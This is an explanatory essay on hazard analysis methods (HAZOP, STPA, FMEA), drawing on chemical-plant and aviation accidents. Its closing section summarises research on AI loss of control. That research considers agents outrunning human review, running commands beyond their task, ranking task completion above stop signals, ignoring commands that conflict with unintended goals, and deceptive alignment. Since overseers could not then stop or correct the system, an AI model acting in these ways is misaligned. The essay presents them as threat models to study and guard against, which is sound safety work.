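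The formula works only if the teams find hazards independently, so that a hazard's presence on A's list makes it no more likely to be on B's. Caseley and colleagues warn that the estimate will be biased if some hazards are easier to find than others. This can happen even if every hazard can be found. Suppose that a plant has 100 easy hazards and 100 difficult ones, and that each team has a 90% chance of finding each easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding each difficult one. On average, each team will find 90 easy hazards and 10 difficult ones. Both teams will find 81 of the same easy hazards and 1 of the same difficult ones, so the formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122. The true total is 200, so each team has found 50% of the hazards, not the 82% that the estimate implies.

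Caseley and colleagues say that the contractors' shared requirements, standard and techniques increased confidence in the results. Sharing these makes it fairer to compare the contractors, but it reduces confidence in any estimate of what both missed, because teams that use the same prompts on the same description are likely to have the same gaps. By inference, two overseers who question an AI about a plan could agree closely and both miss something that the AI left out of its description.

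The consultancy's 5% can therefore be correct even if accident investigators often find that HAZOP teams had missed something important. If engineers at the plant with 145 hazards eliminate all 105 that the teams found, every later accident will come from the other 40. Investigators will then correctly report that the analysis missed the hazard every time, even though the teams agreed on 95% of their findings. They would be wrong to conclude from those accidents that HAZOP finds nothing.

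The Process Improvement Institute describes a shared gap of this kind. It says that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, but that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance. Two expert teams told to study only routine operation could agree almost perfectly about the hazards behind the other 20% to 30% of major accidents, and both miss the rest. These are also the consultancy's own figures, and it sells the broader studies it recommends.

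A second team is more informative if it works differently from the first. Suppose a third team uses another method, or talks to the maintenance staff, and also lists 100 hazards. If only 75 of them are on A's list, the estimate based on A and the third team rises to 133. That is still below 145, but the plant's owners can see from it that the first two teams' agreement was misleading. The comparisons of STPA with older methods are useful in a similar way, even where they don't settle which method is better.

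### Measuring a study without a second team

Most companies can't afford two full studies, so some recent research looks for signs of quality in a single one. In *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen had earlier developed a checklist for evaluating how a team carried out its analysis, and had several people assess the same analysis independently to see whether they agreed.

*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), by Mukharror and colleagues, compared the safeguards recorded in 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia with those on the plant drawings, where the total can be counted. The safeguards included alarms, automatic shutdown systems and pressure relief valves. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and the consistency of the method, and it tended to improve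 when teams later repeated a study.

*Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes extending the idea from safeguards to hazards. It compares a team's scenarios with established lists, such as an American Petroleum Institute standard for offshore platforms, and illustrates this with a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. A regulator could use such a check to catch a careless study with fairly little effort. But a standard list contains hazards the industry already knows about, so a team could match every item and still miss all 40 hidden hazards in the example above.

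## Why do systematic questions still miss hazards?

A structured analysis prevents an accident only if the system description includes the hazard, the team asks about it, the team gets the right answer, and somebody acts on that answer. In the acid transfer, the leftover bleach could slip through at any of these stages:

- Missing from the description: the drawing doesn't show that the bleach job uses the same pipe.
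- Not asked: the drawing shows the shared pipe, but the team skips AS WELL AS or rules cleaning out of scope.
- Answered wrongly: the team asks what else might be in the pipe, and someone wrongly says that the operators always flush it.
- Not acted on: the team recommends a separate pipe for acid, and nobody fits one.

Chlorine escapes in all four cases, but a better set of guide words would help only in the case where the question was skipped. The Danish distillation study by Taylor and colleagues helps tell the stages apart because it records what the team found at each point, what they had missed until then and, often, why.

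### What each analysis added at the Danish plant

The distillation unit separated methanol, which is flammable and poisonous, from a urethane product. Steam heated the mixture in a kettle, a condenser turned the vapour back into liquid, and a programmed controller operated the valves. The team's safety rule was that no single equipment failure or operating error should release liquid or put the plant under too much pressure.

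The team did the HAZOP before anyone had written the operating procedures, and it led to 12 changes. Once the procedures were written, the team went through their 15 steps with action error analysis and counted another 23 changes (two of the 23 entries in the published list read only "Deleted"). Three people then spent about 20 minutes on a hazard tree, a checklist laid out as a fault tree and based on some 2,000 accidents, and found one more hazard.

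Taylor and colleagues estimated what share of the about 200 significant hazards each step had contributed. The table gives their percentages and the counts calculated from them.

| Analysis, in the order used | Share found so far | Hazards added |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% | about 70 |
| Action error analysis | 99% | about 128 |
| Hazard tree | 99.5% | about 1 |
| Safety officer's checks | 100% | about 1 |

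During commissioning, when the engineers tested the plant and started it up, they found about 20 more hazards that nobody could have identified from the drawings. The desk analyses had found about 200 of the 220 hazards, or roughly 90%.

The Danish figure of 35% for HAZOP depends on the order in which the methods were used, because each method was credited only with hazards that the earlier ones had missed. If action error analysis had come first, the credit might have been divided quite differently, and HAZOP might have added very little. The total is also based on the assumption that the team had found every hazard by the end of commissioning, and it leaves out repair and maintenance. Suokas's figure of 89% for HAZOP counted only the kinds of hazard that HAZOP is meant to find. The Danish figure is more relevant to a plant's owner, who also has to deal with the other kinds.

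### What the drawings left out

Taylor and colleagues examined why action error analysis had found so much even though the HAZOP was supposed to cover every disturbance. A plant that runs continuously has one normal state, and a HAZOP team can ask about departures from it. A batch plant has a different normal state at each step, and without the procedures the team didn't know what those states were. For example, one valve could stay open from the previous step. The team hadn't considered that anyone would open the valve, so they had no reason to ask what would happen if it failed to close.

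The team also lacked information about what parts of the design were for. It didn't question why there were two particular valves until it went through the operation of the plant, and one of them turned out to be unnecessary. Taylor and colleagues concluded that designers should document the purpose of every vessel, control device and operating step.

Other hazards lay at the boundary of the described system. The analysis officially stopped at the coupling to an underground tank, but during the action error analysis the team followed some consequences past that point and found that the tank needed a vacuum breaker, which lets air in so that emptying the tank does not create a vacuum. Taylor and colleagues advise choosing a boundary by asking which hazards it will leave out, and why.

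Some problems did not appear in any document. The drain cocks on the kettle's steam jacket pointed at the covering of a nearby pipe, so a jet of hot water would have bounced off it and splashed the operator. The engineers fixed this with a few short pieces of pipe, but drawings rarely show such details. The drawings also omitted heights, which made it easy to overlook that liquid standing high in a pipe can run back through a pump. The distillation residue formed a scum that made it impossible to fill a drum in one go, which Taylor and colleagues thought hardly anyone could have predicted.

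Gaps of this kind are common because of when HAZOPs take place. Drawing on his experience of leading these studies in New Zealand, Feltoe (2013) says in *HAZOP failure* that teams usually meet before the three-dimensional models and detailed pipe drawings are available, so they cannot assess anything that depends on where equipment stands. He recommends a separate layout review later. He also warns that the study of any area that engineers change afterwards becomes meaningless if there is no system for controlling changes.

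An overseer who sees the steps in an AI's plan, but not the state of the system before and after each one, would be in much the same position as the Danish HAZOP team. This is an inference from one plant, though the reason for the gap doesn't depend on chemistry.

### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

A team with all the documents it needs can still overlook whole periods of a plant's life. Taylor and colleagues note that HAZOP teams usually concentrate on normal operation. After commissioning, they recommended three extra prompts for action error analysis: stopping a step, restarting it after a stop, and shutting the plant down.

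Systematic questions can miss a disturbance at the distillation unit that can occur even when the heater, pump and condenser are all in working order. The urethane distils under vacuum, which lowers its boiling point. If the plant stops, the pressure rises. When the plant restarts, the steam can heat the kettle faster than the pump can restore the vacuum, so the liquid boils at a higher temperature than intended. The vapour is then too hot for the condenser, passes through it and may block the cold trap behind it.

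In 2005, a restart at BP's Texas City refinery led to a much worse accident, which the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated. *Some Observations about Major Chemical Accidents from Recent CSB Investigations* (Visscher, 2008) describes how operators fed liquid into a tall distillation tower for several hours without opening the valves that would let it out. The level reached 14 to 15 times normal. As the liquid warmed, it expanded, overflowed through the relief system and erupted from a stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

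Another explosion followed the cleaning of a reactor at Formosa Plastics' vinyl chloride plant in 2004. An operator had cleaned the reactor from the upper floor and went downstairs to drain it, but he turned the wrong way and tried to open the drain valve of a reactor that was in use. An interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action) kept the valve shut, but he used an emergency override that was within easy reach. Vinyl chloride poured out and exploded, killing five people and destroying the plant.

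Accident summaries like these don't show whether an earlier team asked the right question, but they do suggest that a team could have asked it. Applying "action on wrong object", a standard prompt in action error analysis, to the step "open the drain valve" leads almost directly to the Formosa accident. A team that got that far could still have dismissed the hazard by answering "the interlock will stop it" and moving on.

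### Questions that the team ruled out or was too tired to ask

Teams often stop their analysis at the interlock. In *PHAs*, a list of frequent oversights, the safety consultants Miller and Lakhani (2025) say that teams often dismiss a serious scenario because it would take two independent failures at once ("double jeopardy"). They object that catastrophes have rarely come from a single cause. At the Danish plant, the team analysed an operator's mistake together with a failed interlock only where the result would be directly dangerous.

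Some such rule is necessary because there are so many pairs of failures, but it works only if the two failures are independent. At Formosa they were not, because the operator who had gone to the wrong reactor overrode the interlock in the belief that the reactor was empty of product and the interlock was in his way. His belief is an inference, but it's hard to explain his action otherwise. Miller and Lakhani suggest that for severe outcomes the team should assume that the bad event has happened and ask how anyone would detect it and limit the damage, even if nobody can name a cause. This keeps the scenario in the discussion without requiring the team to list every combination of failures.

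Teams also leave out questions when they lack time. Feltoe says organisers often tell the HAZOP leader how many days are available instead of asking how many the study needs. The other problem he often meets is a design that nobody has properly reviewed beforehand. When time is short, he would rather study some parts thoroughly and list the rest as not done than go quickly through everything. The report will then be incomplete, but readers will know where the gaps are.

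Tiredness is harder to see in a report. Feltoe says the first sign is that people stop responding, and he recommends a break every hour. Pasman and Rogers say a team that has worked all morning will be much less productive in the afternoon, so they recommend half-day sessions. Grindsted's engineers preferred meetings of no more than two or three hours. They warned that a team gets faster as it learns the technique, but may become more superficial because repeating familiar questions is tiring.

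The Danish team found a partial remedy in printing common causes on its HAZOP forms. It had written down causes from memory in an earlier HAZOP of a larger design, then used the printed forms for the distillation unit. On the equipment that appeared in both designs, the team recorded 9 disturbances the first time and 19 the second, and the number of changes rose from 2 to 12. The comparison isn't clean, because the team had already analysed similar equipment by the second study. But Taylor and colleagues noticed that the printed causes helped most near the end of a long session, when people were running out of ideas and patience.

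### Right question, wrong answer

The Danish team did ask whether the condenser could block. It recognised that the product might freeze inside if the cooling water was too cold, but judged that this wasn't serious. The water was supposed to be warmer than the product's freezing point, and a disc designed to burst under pressure would protect the plant if the condenser did block. But the water was sometimes colder than expected, and blockages were more frequent than the team had assumed. Taylor and colleagues think the team was also distracted by another cause of blockage it had just solved, a lack of heating on the pipes.

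They conclude more generally that an analyst can often see from a plant's structure that a disturbance is possible, but its size depends on numbers that may not exist yet. For example, the HAZOP prompt LESS temperature leads the team to consider cold water, but they still need data to estimate how cold the water will be in November.

Miller and Lakhani describe a related problem, in which the answer is correct but too vague to be useful. Many teams write only "potential overpressurization" in the consequences column. A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure may bulge and survive, but at 3.5 times it will almost certainly rupture. A reader can't judge from that entry whether the safeguards are adequate.

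A wrong answer in one analysis can also carry over into later ones. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners within ten days, one of them in flight. In both, a short circuit in one cell caused overheating that spread to neighboring cells. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) traces the mistaken assessment of this hazard to a 2006 test in which the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell to create a short circuit. From this one documented test, GS Yuasa concluded that a short circuit would not spread or start a fire.

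Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, based its fault tree and FMEA on that conclusion. Boeing reviewed the analysis and used it in its own assessment, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's, but none of them found the problem. The assessment treated a battery giving off smoke as an extremely rare event, but the two incidents occurred within the first 52,000 flight hours.

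GS Yuasa had some reason for confidence, since none of its more than 14,000 similar cells in service had overheated in this way. That record was evidence about how often a cell fails, but not about whether a failure would spread, because there had been no failures to observe. The analysts had asked about the right hazard and chosen a suitable method, and a more careful fault tree would have given the same wrong result.

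An industry can share a wrong answer too. In a third accident, a nearly forty-year-old heat exchanger at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, burst during a maintenance operation and killed seven employees. Hot hydrogen had been damaging the steel for years. According to the CSB, Tesoro, like other companies, had used published curves to predict which equipment was at risk, and the curves were unreliable because they were based on past experience that might not match actual operating conditions. A second team of experts would probably have used the same curves and reached the same answer.

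### Warnings that nobody followed through

The most serious hazard found during commissioning in Denmark was that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time, letting boiling methanol pour out. This broke the team's own rule about single failures, and a simple check of the plant's boundary revealed it.

Looking back through its action sheets, the team found that it had already identified the problem in a general form. It had changed the interlocks on the emptying valves and fitted self-closing nozzles to most of the receiving tanks. There had been some doubt about adding a second valve below the kettle, because thick residue might freeze in it. The action sheet was ambiguous and the partial changes had reduced the problem, so nobody found a complete solution.

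Taylor and colleagues say in their conclusions that all the recommendations went directly into the design. That may be true of the recommendations as written, but the kettle valve shows that it can mean little if the wording is unclear. For such cases, they propose repeating the analysis on the solution to a safety problem once the team has found it. Here, the timing of the meetings delayed that second analysis until the last days of testing. An overseer would similarly question an AI's revised plan, even if the AI had truthfully described the danger and said that it would deal with it.

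A safeguard can also be removed later. An interlock at the Danish plant stopped the flow of residue into a drum when the weighing machine's pointer reached 100 kilograms. But another 5 to 10 kilograms then ran out of the pipe and moved the pointer past its sensor, so an operator who pressed the button again could overfill the drum. The engineers added a second interlock that required an empty drum. They later removed it because the operators needed an extra drum there to catch drips. The worst likely result was some cleaning, so removing it may have been sensible, but a more important safeguard could be removed in the same way.

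At Texas City, people had known about some of the faults beforehand. The CSB found that supervisors knew of problems with the instrument that measured the tower's level, but signed off on equipment checks that no one had done. In 1997 the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had replaced the drum that received the overflow with an identical one. It did not connect the new drum to a flare, although its own standards recommended doing so during a major modification. Miller and Lakhani's list of ten common oversights ends with failing to follow up recommendations or improperly rejecting them.

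### Analyses that leave people's beliefs unchanged

Rae and Alexander focus on cases where an analysis leaves managers unconvinced that there is a problem, rather than cases where managers ignore a warning because of cost or carelessness. They use the term probative blindness for a safety activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". ("Probative" means serving to prove something.) They searched four disasters for activities that people had expected to provide information about safety, that were linked to the eventual cause, and that had changed nobody's mind.

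In 2009, an Australian government programme paid for home insulation. That February, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil insulation. The officials then held workshops with outside risk consultants and drew up a risk register. The final version, finished in April, no longer included training, competence or workplace safety. Four young installers later died, two of them electrocuted when they used metal staples with the foil. The consultants said afterwards they had only been running the process and the department was supposed to know the risks. The department said it had hired the consultants as the experts.

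The insulation workshops used less rigorous methods than HAZOP but divided roles similarly. A HAZOP leader is also an expert in the procedure rather than the plant, and depends on the team for knowledge of the plant. If the leader and the team each think the other is supplying that knowledge, they can complete every form without anyone examining the hazard.

In other cases, people received a warning and decided that the test was at fault. During a pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to see whether the cement at the bottom would hold. The pressure rose again, which should have meant that the well had failed. Instead, the crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding pipe squeezed the drill pipe, and changed the test. Thomas emphasised a clogged pipe, but Rae and Alexander give more weight to the crew's expectations, because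 the crew had already seen several readings that should have worried them.

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers used a computer tool to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the wing. The tool predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers believed it exaggerated and judged the damage acceptable. They were still uneasy, but much of their uncertainty was lost before the message reached the mission's managers.

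Rae and Alexander suggest several conditions that make this more likely. People may already believe strongly that the system is safe, or they may see the analysis as a way to satisfy a regulator. Sometimes the project's schedule leaves no time to fix anything the analysts find. Rae and Alexander present these explanations as cautious hypotheses because they chose four famous disasters and worked backwards. Their test looks for unchanged beliefs, but a good HAZOP of a safe plant will also leave everyone as confident as before, so an unchanged belief is a bad sign only if it was wrong. They accept that people can recognise probative blindness only in hindsight.

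The Deepwater Horizon crew could reinterpret the last test as a success, although it would have failed if they had applied the criteria strictly. A team can make such reinterpretation harder by writing down, before it asks a question, which answers would stop the work. The same precaution seems reasonable for an overseer who wants an AI's plan to go ahead.

### Are these faults of practice or of method?

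Defenders of the established methods can reply that almost every case above involves people using a method badly. Mark Kaszniak of the CSB takes roughly this view in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009). He blames "continued misapplication" for hazards that companies fail to detect or appreciate, even though industry had used these techniques for over 30 years and US regulations had required them for certain processes since the early 1990s. Most of Feltoe's causes of failure are also faults of practice, such as tired teams, untrained leaders, and engineers who answer every deviation with reasons why it can't happen.

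Paul Baybutt argued in 2015 that many of the weaknesses belong to HAZOP itself. *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, a summary of his critique by the safety consultancy Primatech, lists the limitations of the guide words, the lack of guidance on finding causes, the difficulty of handling several deviations at once, and the "deceptive sense of security" that comes from HAZOP's apparent structure. Primatech sells training and software for hazard analysis, so it has an interest in the subject, but several of these weaknesses also appear in the Danish study. Taylor and colleagues attributed some of the oversights they found to poor application and others to problems that the method systematically excludes.

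How good the defenders' reply is depends on the stage at which the hazard slipped through.

- Missing from the description: the reply is weak. The Danish HAZOP team could not have asked about steps that nobody had written down, however carefully it worked. Its defenders could say that good practice includes another analysis once the procedures exist, and an inspection once the plant does. That is good advice, but it concedes that one HAZOP isn't enough.
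- Not asked: the reply is about half right. A team that omits shutdown, or hurries through the last ten pipelines, is applying the method badly. But guide words produce hundreds of similar questions, and people predictably get tired of them. Baybutt's list includes this sort of interaction between the method's vulnerabilities and human limitations. The method also has no prompt for combinations of failures.
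- Answered wrongly: better practice would have helped with the 787, because the manufacturer could have run more tests. It would have helped less with the condenser, since nobody yet had the figures. In both cases what the team needed was knowledge about the system, and no hazard identification method supplies that.
- Not acted on: the reply is strong. The Danish team had found the kettle valve problem, and a clearer action sheet might have been enough to get it solved. The method can help a little by requiring a named person and a date, but it can't make managers spend money.

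Even where the reply is correct, it may not be very reassuring. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) consider a similar defence of quantitative risk assessment, the practice of calculating how likely accidents are. Its supporters distinguish good assessments from bad ones, but Rae and colleagues argue that this helps only if there is a robust way to recognise the flaws in a particular assessment. They propose asking a more practical question, whether people who set out to do an assessment are likely to do it well.

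The test seems fair for any method, although it was not written about HAZOP. If teams regularly run out of time, leave out maintenance and write ambiguous action sheets, a company deciding whether to rely on a HAZOP should expect its own team to do some of these things. It can check for a few of them without repeating the study. For instance, an auditor can see from the worksheets whether the team considered shutdown, and can visit the plant to see whether the recommended valve has been fitted.

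Wrong answers are much harder for reviewers to spot. The Boeing and FAA specialists who reviewed the 787 battery analysis had its fault tree and FMEA. To find the error, they would have had to ask what evidence showed that a short circuit's effects would stay within one cell, and then decide that a single nail-penetration test was not enough.

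## What has been learned from applying these methods to AI systems?

In the published applications of these methods to AI, researchers or engineers examine a system that contains the AI, much as they would examine a chemical plant. People answer the questions from documents, tests and their own knowledge, without asking the AI what it plans to do.

Most of this work is recent. Researchers published a hazard analysis of code-generating models in 2022, and in 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Rismani and colleagues studied FMEA and STPA through interviews and case studies. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that researchers have used both methods to look for ethical and social risks in machine-learning systems, but that both take a lot of time and effort.

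AI companies seem to work less formally. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at the safety frameworks of the companies that build the most capable models. Some of the frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none describes a systematic way of identifying hazards. The hazards these companies find presumably depend heavily on who takes part, as they did at ICI before HAZOP.

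### New guide words for a factory vehicle

Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adapted HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees for a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, though his proposals are not its policy. The vehicle senses its surroundings with cameras and lasers, and an AI makes all the steering and speed decisions. His HAZOP worksheet has new guide words, including these:

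- Misinterpretation, applied to the sensor input: the vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space.
- Overconfidence, applied to path planning: the vehicle is too sure that it will clear an obstacle and tries a risky manoeuvre.
- Drift, applied to the control system: the factory changes over time, and the vehicle starts to move erratically.

Standard guide words such as NO and MORE can lead a team to a failure that nobody has seen before. The new words, such as "overconfidence", name known problems with AI, so they work more like a checklist. They should stop a team of traditional engineers from forgetting those problems, but they are less likely to reveal an unfamiliar one.

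Chambers also used layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. In his example, drift causes a navigation error once in ten years. The four safeguards are an AI that detects anomalies, an operator who can override the vehicle remotely, a separate laser-based system for avoiding collisions, and an emergency stop button. Their failure probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, so the expected number of collisions a year is

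0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

This is ten times better than the target of 0.00001, but the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. According to the same worksheet, the anomaly detector may fail along with the main AI if engineers trained both on similar data. If it always did, the margin would disappear. The remote override and the stop button both need an operator to react. If one inattentive person is responsible for both, they count as a single safeguard, and that alone would eliminate the margin. With both problems, the result becomes 0.0001, ten times worse than the target. The frozen computer in the acid plant caused the same kind of error.

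Chambers says the case study provides practical evidence for his approach, but he calls the worksheets conceptual and doesn't compare them with accidents involving real vehicles.

### An assistant that reschedules meetings

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, considered a much simpler system, an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent is a language model that can act through three software tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, the user books a medical appointment at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting as agreed, but its email to the colleague reveals what the appointment is for, even though all three tools have worked correctly.

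Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to find such hazards. They listed the people whom the agent affects, asked what each of them values, and treated the opposite as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so a late notice is a loss too. They wrote two rules from these losses: no email may contain information that is private from its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to an email to everyone attending.

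They then described the system in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. Without the rules, Alloy's software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. It found none when it searched every sequence up to a set length with the rules in place.

This is stronger evidence that a safeguard would work than a HAZOP team usually has, at least if the real tools match the model. But it doesn't show that the list of hazards is complete. If the analysts had forgotten the other people at the meeting, they wouldn't have written the second rule, and the software would still have reported that the agent obeyed every rule it was given.

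Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job. They argue that a general-purpose agent is hard to make safe because its scope is too wide for anyone to state its requirements easily.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Two studies have applied STPA to an agent that writes code and runs experiments inside the company that built it. Mylius based his on a published outline of a safety argument for such an agent. He drew a control structure that included developers, auditors, monitoring software and the agent. He then worked from losses to unsafe commands and their causes, which ranged from software bugs to conflicts between research progress and security.

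He concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, which is plausible, but he had no unstructured analysis of the same system for comparison. He recommends that a company run a pilot, compare the results with the hazards its current techniques have identified, and record the cost.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event, HAZOP because it assumes a clear design intent, and FMEA because it concentrates on individual components.

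One of their eight hazards shows how the analysis proceeds:

1. The hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
2. Turning this round gives a constraint, which is that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy. A second constraint covers what happens if they don't. The company must detect the mismatch, then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model.
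3. One relevant command is the safety team's order to shut down an instance, meaning one running copy of the model.
4. The unsafe control action is that the team gives this order too late, after the model has already produced something harmful.
5. One possible cause is that the team recognises the problem but has to wait for a slow approval procedure. Another is that the warning gets stuck in a queue.

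In this account, the safeguards could have been adequate for last year's model and become inadequate when the company installed a faster one, even though nothing broke.

The public documents suggest that the delay before a person reviews a harmful action could be significant. Where they give a figure, a person reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent's session ends. Some sessions last for hours, so if an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session and no automatic check blocks it, a reviewer may not see it for seven and a half hours. One remedy in the analysis is to slow the agent down, or hold its outputs, until the people overseeing it can keep up.

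The analysis also covers shutting down an instance that is working normally. Such a false alarm can make staff less willing to give or obey the next shutdown order.

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and then had another instance sort them into about 30 general types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and that other analysts would probably arrive at different hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that also uses a language model. Its rules require the model to ask the engineer after each major section what to add, remove or explain further, and to ask when the system description is unclear instead of making unstated assumptions.

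Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, they looked for gaps in the published descriptions of how companies govern their models. They found a named role that can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no named role that can pause or restrict a model. They don't conclude that nobody has this authority, since a company may not have published it, but a regulator could ask who has it.

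They used the second method to examine how safeguards can weaken through ordinary use. For example, a human reviewer receives the agent's code along with the agent's explanation of it. Even a careful reviewer may end up checking that the code does what the explanation says instead of judging the code independently. This seems likely, but they inferred it from how the work is organised and didn't observe any reviewers.

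### Ready-made prompts for loss of control

Analysts who are new to AI may not know what to ask when they reach the causes of an unsafe command. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote a table of prompts for this stage. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They started with a simple arrangement in which people operate and oversee a system that contains an AI. For each part of the control loop, they considered which characteristics of AI could make control inadequate. Their prompts lead analysts to consider the following possibilities, among others:

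- The organisation depends on the AI so heavily that it puts up with inadequate safety limits.
- The AI processes information much faster than the people overseeing it.
- The AI has goals that its designers didn't intend, and obeys a command only if the command doesn't interfere with them.
- The AI understands the purpose of the system better than its operator does, and ignores a command because obeying it would be dangerous.

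The last of these complicates the analysis. STPA treats a command that has no effect as a possible cause of harm, but in this case the command itself is dangerous. An analyst has to consider both cases, because a rule that the AI must always obey would remove the first hazard and leave the second.

Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to use, and many of the rows applied. This is weak evidence, since they wrote both the table and the example. They did not compare it with any other method and do not claim that it is complete. They also left out systems with several interacting AI agents and systems in which an AI is the controller.

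### Asking about the inside of a learned model

All these studies apply the methods to the system around the model, or to the model as a whole. Applying them to the model's internal parts is much harder, because HAZOP starts from what each part of a design should do. The pipe in the acid transfer should carry 50 litres a minute, so the team knows that MORE means a flow above that. A language model consists of a huge number of numerical values that training adjusts automatically. No engineer decided what any one of them should do, so a team has no intended behaviour to apply MORE or REVERSE to.

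A team can still state an intention for the model's behaviour, such as "stop when a person is in the way", and apply the guide words NO and LATE to it. Chambers works at roughly this level. But this makes the whole model a single node, as if a HAZOP team had to treat a refinery as one vessel. The team can describe what goes wrong but has little to help it find the causes.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, say that traditional safety engineering needs a visible design and a definite place of use. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance staff approach. An analysis that didn't specify where the robot would be used would have to cover every possible use.

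This problem is extreme for general-purpose models. AI companies deal with it partly by setting capability thresholds, such as the ability to automate a cyber-attack, and testing whether a model has reached them. McDermid and colleagues point out that, in traditional terms, these thresholds are neither hazards nor failure modes. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but whether that leads to harm depends on who uses the model, what it is connected to and which safeguards surround it.

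FMEA is difficult to apply for a different reason: analysts have to know the failure modes beforehand, as they do for a valve. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents built on language models fail less predictably than rule-based software, and their errors can compound as they act. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that take spoken or written instructions. Existing automated hazard analysis tools typically start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and look up the risks of each. But if someone asks a robot to put a full kettle on the shelf above a cot, the danger comes from the combination of hot water, height and a baby, which isn't in the entry for "lift". *ARGOS* proposes reasoning from the attributes of the objects involved.

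Analysts can fill in an FMEA worksheet for an AI system, but the entries may be too broad to be much use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample row for the training process meant to align the AI with human intentions. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment occurs", and the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. That would be a very serious failure, but the description is closer to "the plant explodes" than to "the valve sticks open", so it gives an engineer little idea of what to inspect.

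The same row, extended to rank the risk, gives the severity as catastrophic and the likelihood as "low but non-zero", which could mean one in ten or one in a billion. A company could count a valve's failures over many years of service, but the failure rates for an AI are mostly unknown, and figures for one model may not apply to its replacement. Chambers gives numerical ranks for his vehicle but no failure data to support them. Carlucci and colleagues decided not to rank their hazards, because doing so from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

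### The reply that STPA needs only a control structure

Supporters of STPA can answer much of this. An analyst doesn't have to know what happens inside a model to ask what follows if it sends an email too early. STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe, so a team could start with 12 questions about the calendar agent's three tools. Carlucci and colleagues report that they were able to use the standard STPA procedure. Mylius argues that many hazards come from interactions between a model and the filters, monitors and people around it, which analysts can study without looking inside the model.

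The reply is convincing for narrow agents, and many good remedies also act from outside the agent. A rule that blocks private data from emails works whether the agent misunderstood the data, forgot the rule or meant to leak it.

It is less convincing for an agent with very general tools. Carlucci and colleagues' table treats "execute shell commands" (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) as a single control action, and includes the danger that the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task. Such commands can copy files, delete a database or install a program, so that one entry covers most of what could go wrong. The control structure is compact because it groups all these different operations under one control action.

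In STPA, the analyst also has to consider the inside of the model again when asking why the AI would give an unsafe command. For the subway doors, an engineer could read the software and see that "zero" meant "below 2 kilometres an hour". Nobody can yet read a language model's picture of the world as reliably. For instance, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that an agent may have learned to put finishing a task ahead of obeying a stop signal. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a tester would have to run the agent to check it.

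Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for AI far more capable than people, which might be impossible to control. They suggest that trying it could still be useful, because designers who can't draw a working control structure would have a reason not to build the system.

### Have the predictions been checked?

None of these studies reports a test of its predicted hazards against later AI incidents. Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and that doing so would require information only the companies have. The evidence is therefore weaker than for chemical plants, where researchers have at least compared analyses with accident reports.

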